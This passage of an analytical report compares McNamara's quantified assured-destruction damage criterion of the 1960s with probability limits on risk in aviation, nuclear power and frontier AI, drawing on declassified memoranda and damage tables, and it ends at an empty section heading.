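# Quantified unacceptable-damage criteria and the setting of risk limits for AI catastrophe

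## What is an unacceptable-damage criterion, and how does it differ from a limit on risk?

An unacceptable-damage criterion is a stated share of a country's population and industry whose destruction is considered so great a loss that no government would knowingly risk it. The best-known example dates from the 1960s, when US officials under Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara decided that American nuclear forces must be able, even after a Soviet surprise attack, to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet Union's people and destroy 50 percent of its industry. A limit on risk, by contrast, is the highest probability of a given harm that a regulator, a company or the public will accept from an activity, such as flying airliners or running a nuclear reactor. Governments, AI developers and researchers are now trying to set such limits for catastrophes that advanced AI might cause.

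An unacceptable-damage criterion sets the minimum harm that a government must be able to inflict, while a limit on risk sets the maximum risk that people are willing to face. Both define what is enough. McNamara's analysts asked how much destructive power was enough, and safety engineers ask how safe is safe enough.

### Deterrence and "how much is enough?"

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out. A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the reply with whatever forces remain. As McNamara (1967) pointed out in the *Mutual Deterrence* speech, strategists normally use "first-strike capability" to mean the ability to eliminate the other side's second-strike forces, not just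 the ability to strike first. In his 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, he had already judged that such a capability was almost certainly out of American reach, because the United States had no prospect of destroying Soviet missile submarines at sea in a sudden attack, or a high enough share of a large missile force in hardened, scattered silos.

American policy instead came to rely on assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after suffering a surprise first strike. McNamara insisted that this ability had to be real and that a potential aggressor had to believe in both the ability and the American will to use it. He also told planners to assume a "worst plausible case" and to make sure that retaliation would still leave the aggressor's society "no longer viable in twentieth-century terms".

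Nobody can size a missile force from a phrase like that. The job of turning it into numbers fell to the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, which the economist Alain Enthoven headed as an assistant secretary from 1965 to 1969. Enthoven belonged to the group of young civilian analysts known as the Whiz Kids, who, as American Heritage recalled when it interviewed him, made enemies with their methods and their occasional lack of tact but contributed to important decisions on military spending. In 1971 he and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published a book about the work and called it *How Much Is Enough?*

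The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book sets out the core calculation. It uses equivalent megatons, which measure the area a warhead destroys by blast and roughly equal its yield in megatons raised to the power 2/3. Blast area grows more slowly than yield, so a ten-megaton bomb counts as about 4.6 equivalent megatons. One hundred one-megaton-equivalent warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industrial capacity. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industrial capacity. Each additional warhead beyond that would add progressively less damage.

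Analysts could calculate how much damage a given force would do, but not how much damage would deter. Enthoven and Smith called the 20-to-25 and 50 percent figures a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", and officials used other figures at other times in the decade. In the memorandum *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara conceded that the government could not state precisely what kinds and amounts of destruction deterrence required, but said it did not need to. The strategist Keith Payne, in a paper that Brookings (2012) posted, later objected that the method only appeared to answer the question "with apparent mathematical precision". His objection is fair about the choice of percentages, but calculating the damage from a number of warheads was more ordinary engineering.

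McNamara paired assured destruction with damage limiting. His 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* describes damage limiting as using offensive and defensive means to reduce the damage an enemy could inflict on the United States and its allies. It included shelters, missile defences and strikes on enemy weapons. Assured destruction took priority over damage limiting in the budget.

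### The vocabulary of risk limits

In risk management, a risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The severity level is the amount of harm, in deaths or money, at which an event counts as a catastrophe. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability of harm of a stated severity, and the highest probability it allows is the tolerable probability. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, distinguish risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society or individual will withstand, from the threshold, which is the level of exposure above which someone must act.

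Aviation has a risk threshold for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Their probability should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A fleet that flew ten million hours a year and only just met this standard would expect one such failure in a century. The severity level is the loss of safe flight, and the tolerable probability is one in a billion. That probability would mean little without a unit of exposure, which here is an hour in the air.

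AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards and serves as a stand-in for risk. For example, a developer might promise tighter security once a model can give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. These thresholds are appealing largely because testing an ability is easier than estimating the chance of a disaster. But the probability of an attack also depends on how many people would try, what else they would need, and how well the safeguards hold. The thresholds also often don't put a number on the ability itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points to phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

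### A floor and a ceiling

It helps to write the two kinds of rule in the same notation. Assured destruction is a floor on the harm that a government can threaten:

**Choose forces F such that P(damage to the enemy ≥ d\*) ≥ c.**

F is the force the government buys, and d\* is the damage criterion, here a percentage of population and a percentage of industry. P is the probability that the force that survives an enemy first strike does at least that much damage, and c is the confidence that planners demand.

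A case from 1963 shows the rule at work. McNamara's objective that November included killing 30 percent of the Soviet population, or 68 million people, and destroying 50 percent of industrial capacity. Kermit Gordon, in his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, used McNamara's own table to argue for slower purchases of Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. Gordon directed the Bureau of the Budget. The table gives the damage that all US strategic forces together would do in mid-1969, for different numbers of Minuteman missiles:

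| Minuteman missiles | Population killed, expected factors | Industry destroyed, expected factors | Population killed, pessimistic factors | Industry destroyed, pessimistic factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

Bombers and submarines could meet the damage criterion without any Minuteman missiles if planners assumed expected factors, but the country needed about a thousand Minutemen if they assumed pessimistic ones. The criterion is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how sure the planners wanted to be. Yet nobody put a number on c. The 1965 memorandum uses the phrase "a high degree of confidence", and in 1961 McNamara explained that he had picked the pessimistic factors to answer the question "What happens if everything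 goes badly?" He thought that combination was relatively improbable but did not say how improbable. The c in the formula is therefore a reconstruction of what the planners were doing.

In the table, damage rises very slowly once the force is large, so raising the criterion slightly then requires a much larger force. If McNamara had set the criterion at 33 percent of the population instead of 30, the required force in the pessimistic column would have been 1,400 missiles instead of 1,000.

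A risk threshold is a ceiling on the harm that people risk:

**Permit an activity only if P(harm to us ≥ d\*) ≤ p\*.**

Here d\* is the severity level, p\* is the tolerable probability, and "us" means whoever the rule protects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Suppose engineers estimate the risk from a new reactor at two in 100,000. Because this falls between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they gain, a requirement known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). If new evidence raised the estimate tenfold, to two in 10,000, the risk would be unacceptable.

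Caution has opposite effects under the two rules. A planner who doubts that the missiles will work buys more of them, while a regulator who doubts that a reactor is safe allows less risk. Each rule also sets a limit in only one direction. An arsenal ten times the required size still meets the damage criterion, so the criterion alone gives no reason to stop buying missiles. Similarly, a limit on risk gives no reason to take any risk at all.

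An AI policy can leave p\* without a number, as the planners of 1963 did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's risk framework, which concentrates on requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial" chance of leading to catastrophe. The framework defines catastrophe as an attack that kills more than a hundred people or does over $1 billion in damage. It therefore sets d\* but describes p\* only as "non-trivial".

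### Whose loss, and who calls it unacceptable

Assured destruction put Soviet citizens at risk. US officials set the criterion, which was in effect a forecast of the damage Soviet leaders would find unbearable, and that forecast could be wrong. A risk threshold concerns losses to the people it protects, so setting one doesn't require predicting an enemy's reaction. It is a choice about values, and the dispute is over who is entitled to make it. Khlaaf and Myers West follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of also deciding how much risk is acceptable. Although the Soviet population had no say in McNamara's criterion, it was somewhat more legitimate in this respect, since an appointed official set it and, by Enthoven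 and Smith's account, the president and Congress accepted it.

The two also differ in whether the harm is intended. Retaliation would have been deliberate, although the purpose of preparing for it was to deter an attack. The threat also had to be public, because it could deter only an adversary that knew about it. No one intends a reactor accident, and a safety limit can work even if no one outside the industry knows the figure. AI misuse falls somewhere between these cases, because the terrorist intends the deaths but the developer does not. For the developer, misuse is still a risk to keep low, so a ceiling is the appropriate form of limit.

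Catastrophes also differ in how many people survive them. The loss of a quarter of the Soviet population, the stated minimum, would have been an unprecedented horror, but three quarters would have survived, and a Soviet leader could weigh that aftermath against the gains from war. After an air crash, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. The catastrophes that people discuss for AI range from xAI's figure of a hundred deaths to human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn that the limit was too loose. One tolerable probability cannot sensibly cover that whole range, so each severity level needs its own.

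Still, a floor on damage and a ceiling on risk both require someone to choose a severity and a probability, and both need a model that connects decisions to damage. McNamara's model in 1961 estimated what share of the weapons would survive the attack, work properly and penetrate Soviet defences. Of 3,440 weapons on alert in the force he recommended for 1965, the model put 2,482 on target under optimistic assumptions, 1,107 under median ones and 399 under pessimistic ones. Between the optimistic and pessimistic cases, the number of weapons on target fell sixfold, but the share of urban-industrial floor space destroyed fell only from 88 to 69 percent. About 80 percent of Soviet industrial floor space stood in the 170 largest cities, so even a badly depleted force could reach most of it, and large errors in the inputs had relatively little effect on the estimated damage. A model of AI catastrophe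 may be more sensitive to errors, since a mistake in one step of the chain that leads from a capability to an attack can carry straight through to the estimated probability.

### Deterrence between AI rivals

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, also borrows from the Cold War, but it is a proposal about how states might restrain each other and sets neither a damage criterion nor a numerical risk threshold. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state racing for sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Sabotage could range from covert tampering with training runs to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each side can destroy the other. Hendrycks and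 Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call the parallel "pedagogical", because MAIM relies on disabling a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates deterrence with the case of Taiwan, where the United States threatens consequences that Beijing would deem unacceptable, and nobody has quantified those either. MAIM does contain a kind of risk limit, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage whenever a rival believes that a project poses an "unacceptable risk", but each state would enforce its own limit on the others without stating it.

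There appears to be no detailed published comparison of McNamara's criterion with limits on AI risk. Khlaaf and Myers West come closest, tracing today's risk thresholds to the Cold War, though through Starr and nuclear power safety. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists arms control among the sources of current thinking about intolerable AI risks, alongside humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. The pairing of a floor with a ceiling, and the contrasts that follow from it, are this report's inferences from these separate literatures.

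## What numbers did McNamara set, and where did they come from?

McNamara never settled on a single damage criterion. Between November 1963 and January 1968, his figure for the Soviet population ranged from 20 to 30 percent, and his figure for industry rose from half to more than two-thirds, then returned to half. Enthoven and Smith reported his last figures, 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. Judging from the documents, the figures seem to have come more from Soviet geography and American force plans than from any knowledge of Soviet leaders.

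### Versions of the criterion

The earliest version survives because Gordon, the budget director, quoted it from McNamara's draft of 13 November 1963. The next appears in the Defense Department's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a December 1964 memorandum to President Johnson. A third appears in the Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft about whether to build a missile defence.

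McNamara announced the policy publicly in February 1965, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which also quotes a speech he gave in September 1967. In Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon gives McNamara's starting percentages but does not date them. Their industry figure matches the 1964 memorandum but not the 1963 draft, so they probably belong to the 1965 announcement. The State Department cites McNamara's posture statement of January 1968, the secretary's yearly report to Congress, for the final figures.

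| Date | Occasion | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1963 | Draft to the president | 30% (68 million) | 50% | 150 cities, the government and military controls |
| December 1964 | Memorandum to the president | 25% (55 million) | More than two-thirds | |
| Probably February 1965 | First public version | 25–30% | Two-thirds | Immediate effects only |
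| November 1965 | Draft to the president | No stated minimum | No stated minimum | A number of warheads, now censored |
| December 1966 | Draft on missile defence | About 20–30% | 50% | Blast and radiation only |
| September 1967 | Public speech | Over one-third | Half | Damage from 400 weapons, not a minimum |
| January 1968 | Report to Congress | 20–25% | 50% | |

The 1963 version covered cities, people, industry, and the Soviet government with its military controls. Only the percentages for people and industry lasted, and those were the only two parts that the Pentagon's damage tables measured.

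In the 1964 memorandum McNamara admitted that the question of how much destruction would deter "cannot be answered precisely". He thought it reasonable to assume that the Soviet Union would not survive as a national society if it lost a quarter of its people and more than two-thirds of its industry. He argued that any industrialised nation would find such destruction intolerable, so the prospect should deter it. He made this argument in two sentences and cited no evidence about Soviet leaders or about how societies had coped with great losses before. His population figures are also inconsistent. His 55 million deaths are 25 percent of 220 million people, but the damage table a few pages later is based on a population of 240 million, of which 55 million is 23 percent.

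A year later, in *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, McNamara wrote that officials "cannot and need not" be precise, and insisted that the country provide the necessary level, whatever it was, "regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved". Taken literally, that is an unlimited commitment to an unspecified amount. In practice he specified the level as a number of warheads, telling Johnson that the ability to deliver that many on Soviet cities would be a completely adequate deterrent. Censors have removed the number, but a costing table in the same draft uses 400 one-megaton warheads.

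The 1966 figures rest on weaker evidence than the others because they come from an unofficial transcription. The official text of a parallel draft by McNamara has the same sentence, but the censor cut the percentages. Another McNamara memorandum from that year, on the strategic forces he wanted for 1968 to 1972, has a similar gap where he named the damage that would deter a deliberate attack. The transcription does fit between the versions before and after it.

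In the passages where McNamara states a criterion, he never explains why it differs from the previous one. If the percentages were estimates of what Soviet leaders could not bear, one would expect new evidence about those leaders to prompt each change, but McNamara offered none.

### The 150 largest cities

The city count in the 1963 version is the best clue to the source of the 1964 percentages. The Defense Department's 1964 memorandum includes a table showing the share of Soviet population and industry in the country's largest cities. The top 50 cities had 18 percent of the people and 52 percent of the industry, the top 100 had 24 and 64 percent, and the top 150 had 27 and 69 percent. McNamara's criterion in the same memorandum was 25 percent of the population and more than two-thirds of the industry, close to the figures for the top 150. A few pages later, he described an attack on about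 150 cities as covering a quarter of the population and two-thirds of the industry.

So the 1964 percentages were probably a target list expressed as shares of the country. McNamara did not say so, and analysts could instead have chosen the number of cities to fit the percentages. But the list already had 150 cities in 1963, when the percentages were different, so it more likely came first.

This doesn't explain why the list had 150 cities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Navy argued in 1959 that the power to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough for retaliation. It was making the case for its Polaris missile submarines at the time. McNamara's figure is in the middle of the Navy's range, though there is no sign that he took it from there.

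McNamara's analysts used the list of 150 cities to compare weapons, by working out what each weapon would cost if it had to attack them all alone. Against existing Soviet defences, the job needed 540 Minuteman missiles, at $2.6 billion over five years; 160 B-52 bombers with a new short-range missile, at $1.8 billion; or 100 of the new bombers that the Air Force wanted, for at least $6 billion. Against improved defences, the costs rose to $4.5 billion, $5.4 billion and at least $16 billion respectively. The new bomber was the most expensive choice either way. A list of 120 or 180 cities would probably have produced the same ranking, so a rough criterion was good enough for comparing weapons. But the level of the criterion directly affects how many weapons to buy.

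### The damage curve

On Enthoven and Smith's curve, the first 100 one-megaton-equivalent warheads would kill 15 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 percent of its industry. The second 100 would add only 6 percentage points to the population killed and 13 to the industry destroyed.

The 1964 memorandum contains an earlier version of the curve that runs up to 1,600 warheads. It flattens in the same way, but its figures at the low end are somewhat lower than Enthoven and Smith's because the Pentagon later revised its estimates. It assumes one-megaton warheads, a population of 240 million and the Soviet Union's limited fallout shelter at the time. The last two columns below, calculated from the others, show the average gain per 100 warheads since the previous row.

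| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry | Added deaths per 100 warheads | Added industry per 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 11% | 50% | 25 million | 50 points |
| 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% | 21 million | 15 points |
| 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% | 11 million | 4.5 points |
| 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% | 6.5 million | 0.8 points |
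| 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% | 3.8 million | 0.5 points |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% | 2.3 million | 0.3 points |

The curve flattens because the attacker hits the largest cities first, and each later warhead goes to a smaller place. McNamara noted that beyond about 850 warheads, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

The damage curve flattens much sooner for industry than for population, because industry was concentrated in fewer places. In both versions of the curve, the first 100 warheads destroy at least half of Soviet industry. The population figure in the final criterion therefore almost entirely determined the requirement, and the 50 percent figure for industry added almost nothing. On Enthoven and Smith's curve, 200 delivered warheads were enough to meet the lower end of the final criterion.

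The population figure depended on whether the Soviets built fallout shelters. With shelters for the whole country, 400 warheads would kill 21 percent of the population instead of 28, while the damage to industry would be the same. Interpolation between the table's rows suggests that an attacker would need roughly 330 warheads to kill a quarter of the population without the shelters and 560 with them.

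Later analysts have called the bend in the curve "McNamara's Knee", a phrase the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) used as a heading in its study of US nuclear war planning. The bend is less definite than the name suggests, since added deaths per 100 warheads fall gradually from 25 million to 2.3 million. A planner concerned with industry could reasonably stop at 200 warheads, while one concerned with population might go on to 800. McNamara thought that returns began to diminish rapidly at about 400.

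The curve does show that very large forces add relatively little damage. Going from 800 warheads to 1,600 would kill another 24 million people, about as many as the first 100 warheads alone would kill, and would add only 3 percentage points of industrial damage. That result was useful to an official trying to resist requests for thousands more missiles, and it didn't require any theory of Soviet psychology.

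For the same reason, the curve cannot show what deters. Its shape depends on where people and factories are, not on how much loss Soviet leaders would accept. According to the 1964 memorandum, the ten largest Soviet cities held 8 percent of the country's population, compared with 25 percent for the ten largest American cities. If Soviet citizens had been as concentrated in big cities as Americans were, deaths would have risen faster with the first warheads, and the bend would have come earlier, at a higher death toll. A criterion taken from the bend would then have been higher too, even if the same Soviet leaders had been facing the same decision about war.

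### Equivalent megatons and the figure of 400

The 1964 table could count warheads directly because every warhead in it had the same yield. Real arsenals mix large and small weapons, so planners counted in equivalent megatons. That measure uses yield to the power of 2/3 because the distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area within that distance grows with the square of the distance.

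Small warheads therefore cover more area per megaton. Three 0.2-megaton warheads have a combined yield of 0.6 megatons, but each counts as 0.34 equivalent megatons, so together they cover slightly more area than a single one-megaton warhead. The unit measures only area, however. Much of the blast from a large warhead on a small town falls on empty country, and the calculation counts that land as if it were city.

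Four hundred equivalent megatons became the planning figure. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?*, a compilation of official estimates of nuclear requirements, attributes to McNamara a 1964 calculation that this was enough for deterrence. On the 1964 curve, 400 one-megaton warheads kill 28 percent of the population and destroy 74 percent of industry, slightly more than that year's criterion of 25 percent and two-thirds.

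The figure refers to warheads that explode over Soviet cities. The United States had to buy many more to allow for losses and failures, and the number depended on Soviet forces. In *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, McNamara put the cost of being able to deliver the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads at $16.8 billion for 1966 to 1975, if Soviet forces grew roughly as intelligence agencies expected. Meeting the same criterion would cost $28.5 billion if the Soviets built far more missiles and put defences around 25 cities.

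Other officials had already arrived at similar numbers. According to Brookings, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, believed that 232 warheads would destroy the Soviet Union, and in 1960 General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief of staff, thought that "a few hundred" missiles were enough to deter it. Both came from services that wanted less money spent on the Air Force's bombers and missiles, so they had reason to favour small numbers. Still, anyone who based the number on Soviet cities was likely to end up in the low hundreds, because the country had a limited number of large ones. The order of magnitude is therefore much easier to defend than the exact figure.

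### The redefinition of industry

The Pentagon changed its measure of "industrial capacity" between the 1964 and 1965 memoranda. The 1964 figures used an index that combined gross industrial product with war-support industries. Those industries were concentrated in a few areas, so a small number of weapons appeared to destroy a large share of the total. In 1965 the analysts switched to gross industrial product alone, which McNamara called a more consistent measure. The switch by itself lowered the estimated industrial damage at every size of attack.

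The new definition may be connected with the fall in the criterion from two-thirds of industry to half. In the 1964 table, 400 warheads destroy 74 percent of industry. In the September 1967 speech that Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes, McNamara said that 400 weapons, averaging more than a megaton each, would destroy half. If the new definition accounts for the difference, then 400 warheads could no longer meet a criterion of two-thirds, and more warheads might not have helped much because the curve is so flat beyond that point. With the criterion lowered to half, the planned force could still have met it.

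No document appears to make this connection, and two facts count against it. McNamara had already used 50 percent in November 1963, two years before the redefinition, so the redefinition cannot be the source of the figure. At most, it could explain why he returned to it. The later estimates also went back up. Enthoven and Smith's curve has 200 warheads destroying 72 percent of industry, more than the 65 percent in the 1964 table, which is hard to reconcile with 400 warheads destroying only half. The Pentagon may have changed its measure again, or McNamara may have been repeating his criterion to the public as a round number. Either way, "50 percent of industry" did not mean quite the same thing throughout the decade.

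### Kaysen's comment on the August 1963 paper

The best evidence on how the criterion began is a comment criticizing a Pentagon paper of 31 August 1963, which proposed a force of 1,200 Minuteman missiles by mid-1969. The State Department has published the comment, and its *List of Documents* identifies it as a note of 25 October from Carl Kaysen, an economist on President Kennedy's national security staff, to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser.

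According to Kaysen's summary, the August paper compared forces of 950, 1,200 and some larger number of Minuteman missiles, holding the rest of the strategic force constant. It chose 1,200 on the grounds of assured destruction, meaning that even under pessimistic assumptions the force could destroy a "sufficient fraction" of Soviet industry and kill a sufficient fraction of the population. The summary gives no figure for a sufficient fraction, but the accompanying table gives figures for damage. Under pessimistic assumptions, 950 missiles along with the other forces would kill 25 percent of the population and destroy 45 percent of industry. The figures were 30 and 51 percent with 1,200 missiles, and 33 and 55 percent with 1,400.

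Kaysen's central question was "How much 'assurance' of how much destruction is enough?" Under expected conditions, 1,200 missiles would kill 71 percent of the Soviet population and 950 would kill 68 percent. He thought this difference clearly could not justify more missiles, so the argument for 1,200 depended on the increase from 25 to 30 percent in the pessimistic case. The extra 250 missiles would cost about a billion dollars over five years. Kaysen thought that "with small changes of emphasis" the same reasoning could have supported 950.

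He then compared the paper with those of the two previous years. The strategic argument had changed each time, while the total number of missiles had barely moved:

| Year of proposal | Main argument | US missiles proposed | Urgent Soviet military targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961, for 1967 | Controlled attack on Soviet forces | 1,987 | 1,225 |
| 1962, for 1968 | Limiting damage to the United States | 2,163 | 848 |
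| 1963, for 1969 | Assured destruction | 1,972 | 750 |

*Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* also supports the first row. It describes how McNamara tested his proposed forces in 1961. He assumed a well-executed Soviet attack, then tabulated the share of various types of Soviet targets that the surviving American weapons could be expected to destroy. Major Smith was a staff officer, not the K. Wayne Smith who later wrote with Enthoven.

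From 1961 to 1963, the proposed missile force fell by 15 missiles, less than 1 percent, while the estimated number of urgent Soviet targets fell by 39 percent. If the planners had based the size of the force on the targets it had to destroy, it would probably have shrunk more. A force aimed at cities didn't have to shrink with the number of military targets, but there was no obvious reason for it to need the same number of missiles as a force designed for a different purpose.

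Kaysen suggested in his covering remarks that the loose connection between the arguments and the numbers might mean McNamara had judged these numbers the lowest the armed services would accept. He decided not to press the matter because the savings in the coming budget were small and he did not want to offer a target to "Goldwaterism", after Barry Goldwater, the hawkish Republican senator who would run for president in 1964. He expected Enthoven to respond to his comment by changing the rationale for the Pentagon's figures "without changing the figures".

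### One chance in 64

Kaysen also tried to estimate how likely the pessimistic case was. It combined six pieces of bad news:

- The Soviets build shelters nationwide and missile defences around 10 to 15 cities, which he counted as one factor.
- Their missile force is at the top of the range that intelligence predicted.
- Their missiles are more reliable than expected.
- Their missiles are more accurate than expected.
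- American weapons are less reliable than expected.
- Fewer American weapons survive the first strike than expected.

He supposed that each of these was as likely as the expected outcome, so that each worked like the toss of a coin. The chance of all six is then

**(1/2)^6 = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent.**

Kaysen thought a one-in-two chance was too high for each worst case, because the Pentagon had described each as the worst consistent with the available evidence. If each had a one-in-four chance, the chance of all six would be one in 4,096.

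The calculation also assumes that the six factors are independent, which is doubtful and which Kaysen did not discuss. A Soviet missile programme that did better than expected might well produce more missiles and also make them more accurate and reliable. Better Soviet missiles would also destroy more American ones on the ground. If those four factors always went together, only three independent factors would remain, and the chance of the worst case would be one in eight with even odds on each. With one-in-four odds on each, it would again be one in 64. Kaysen's two assumptions therefore bias his result in opposite directions, and the result might be reasonable, but the calculation can't establish that.

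One in 64 is the chance that all six factors go wrong, but 950 missiles might also do too little damage if fewer did. On Kaysen's assumptions, the chance that at least five go wrong is seven in 64, or 11 percent, and the table doesn't show how much damage 950 missiles would do in those cases. Even in the worst case, they would kill a quarter of the Soviet population. To justify the larger force, one would have to imagine Soviet leaders who would start a nuclear war if it killed a quarter of their people but not if it killed 30 percent, and who also knew that all six factors favored them.

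Kaysen asked how much insurance the country should buy against such an unlikely event. The 1964 memorandum comes close to answering him, though McNamara did not mention the comment. McNamara wrote that how far to hedge against uncertainty was one of the most difficult judgements to make, and that "no mechanical rule can substitute" for that judgement.

### Was the criterion fitted to the force?

In August 1963 the Pentagon proposed 1,200 missiles and calculated that, on pessimistic assumptions, they would kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 51 percent of industry. In October Kaysen asked how much destruction was enough. On 13 November McNamara's draft to the president called for 30 percent of population and 50 percent of industry. The force he had already proposed barely met both requirements. Each requirement could have needed a different number of missiles, so the match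 on both suggests that somebody took the two figures from the results calculated for 1,200 missiles. McGeorge Bundy, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, later gave a similar account of the final Minuteman force, saying that its size was one Congress would find "acceptably large" and not one McNamara could prove necessary.

But McNamara did not keep adjusting the criterion to protect the force. By November the Pentagon had revised its damage estimates, and in the table that Gordon reproduced, 1,000 missiles produce 30 and 51 percent, and 1,200 produce 32 and 53 percent. McNamara still wanted 1,200 by 1969, and he could have raised the criterion by two or three points to fit that force. He left it unchanged, and within a month Gordon was using it to argue for buying missiles more slowly. Thirty and 50 are also round numbers that someone might choose without looking at any table.

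Enthoven and Smith maintained that the criterion was McNamara's judgement, reached "after careful study and debate". There is good evidence of study behind the move to assured destruction. *Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008) describes General Glenn Kent's work in McNamara's Pentagon, where he arrived in 1962, on every available means of limiting damage to the United States. The main finding was that the Soviets could overwhelm any such measures with a larger attack that cost less than the measures. That is a serious reason to stop justifying forces by how well they would limit damage, and it could explain some of the changes that made Kaysen suspicious. The need to control the budget was another reason, because the services could use the goal of attacking Soviet forces to justify ever more weapons.

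These reasons explain the choice of assured destruction as the goal, but not the choice of 30 percent over 20 or 40. No record seems to survive of anyone debating those alternatives, so the case for fitting remains circumstantial. Most likely, McNamara chose the goal for considered reasons and took his first percentages from a calculation about a force he already intended to build. The 1964 percentages probably came from the list of cities. He could defend either set as an amount of destruction that no sane government would invite, but he could have said the same of much lower figures.

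## Did the criterion limit the arsenal or the war plans?

McNamara's criterion helped him hold down the number of American missiles, though it did not settle what that number should be. It had much less effect on the plans for using them.

Officials can use a damage criterion to decide how many weapons to buy, to explain their policy in public, or to choose targets for the weapons they already have. A working group that reviewed nuclear policy for President Nixon in 1973 called these acquisition, declaratory and employment policy. The State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* (an NSSM was a White House order for a study) concluded that for many years employment policy had had "little influence on acquisition policy". A damage criterion could therefore have a large effect on the Pentagon's budget while hardly affecting how officers assigned warheads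 to targets.

### Holding off the Air Force

In a June 1962 speech, McNamara proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at Soviet military forces and, at least at first, spare the cities. Leaders of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, then asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara kept asking his aide William Kaufmann, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" *In the Shadow of MAD* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001) quotes Kaufmann's account.

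A strategy of attacking weapons set no obvious limit on the size of the American arsenal, because the Soviet Union could create new targets by building more missiles. It could not build large cities nearly as fast, so a criterion based on people and factories gave McNamara a fairly stable limit. Kaufmann called assured destruction "a white lie" and "a device to try to fend off the Air Force".

The criterion seems to have limited the arsenal. The Air Force got 1,000 missiles. Bundy, whom Arms Control Wonk quotes, thought the politically important alternatives were the Air Force's own proposals, which ranged from 2,400 to 10,000.

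The budget for 1967 to 1971 also shows restraint. The armed services proposed strategic programmes costing $50.5 billion over those five years, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion in *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*. The programmes he turned down included full-scale development of a new bomber, and developing and deploying 200 of these would have cost $8.9 billion. He argued that missiles alone could inflict unacceptable damage even after a Soviet first strike. He then compared extra missiles with bombers as insurance in case the missiles performed worse than expected. Against existing Soviet air defences, extra missiles were cheaper unless missile effectiveness fell below about half its expected value, or about 30 percent if those defences improved. He could make this comparison because every option had to restore the same level of damage.

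The criterion accounts for only some of the savings. McNamara also rejected the Army's plan to deploy the Nike-X missile defence, at $12.7 billion over five years, and an Air Force interceptor that needed $4.4 billion in initial investment. Both programmes were meant to limit damage from a Soviet attack, and he thought the Soviets could cheaply offset such defences. The criterion contributed indirectly, because programmes that weren't needed for assured destruction had to compete as optional extras. McNamara also bought more than the criterion required. Although he had argued that missiles were enough, he ordered 210 FB-111 bombers, partly to make the Soviets divide their spending between missile and bomber defences.

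McNamara had also limited the missile force before he had a damage criterion. In November 1961, Taylor told Kennedy that the services thought McNamara's programme was too small and some of Kennedy's own staff thought it was too big (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*). McNamara's proposal that year was almost the same size as the one he justified by assured destruction in 1963. So the criterion gave him a better defence of a limit he had already chosen.

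### The Minuteman decision

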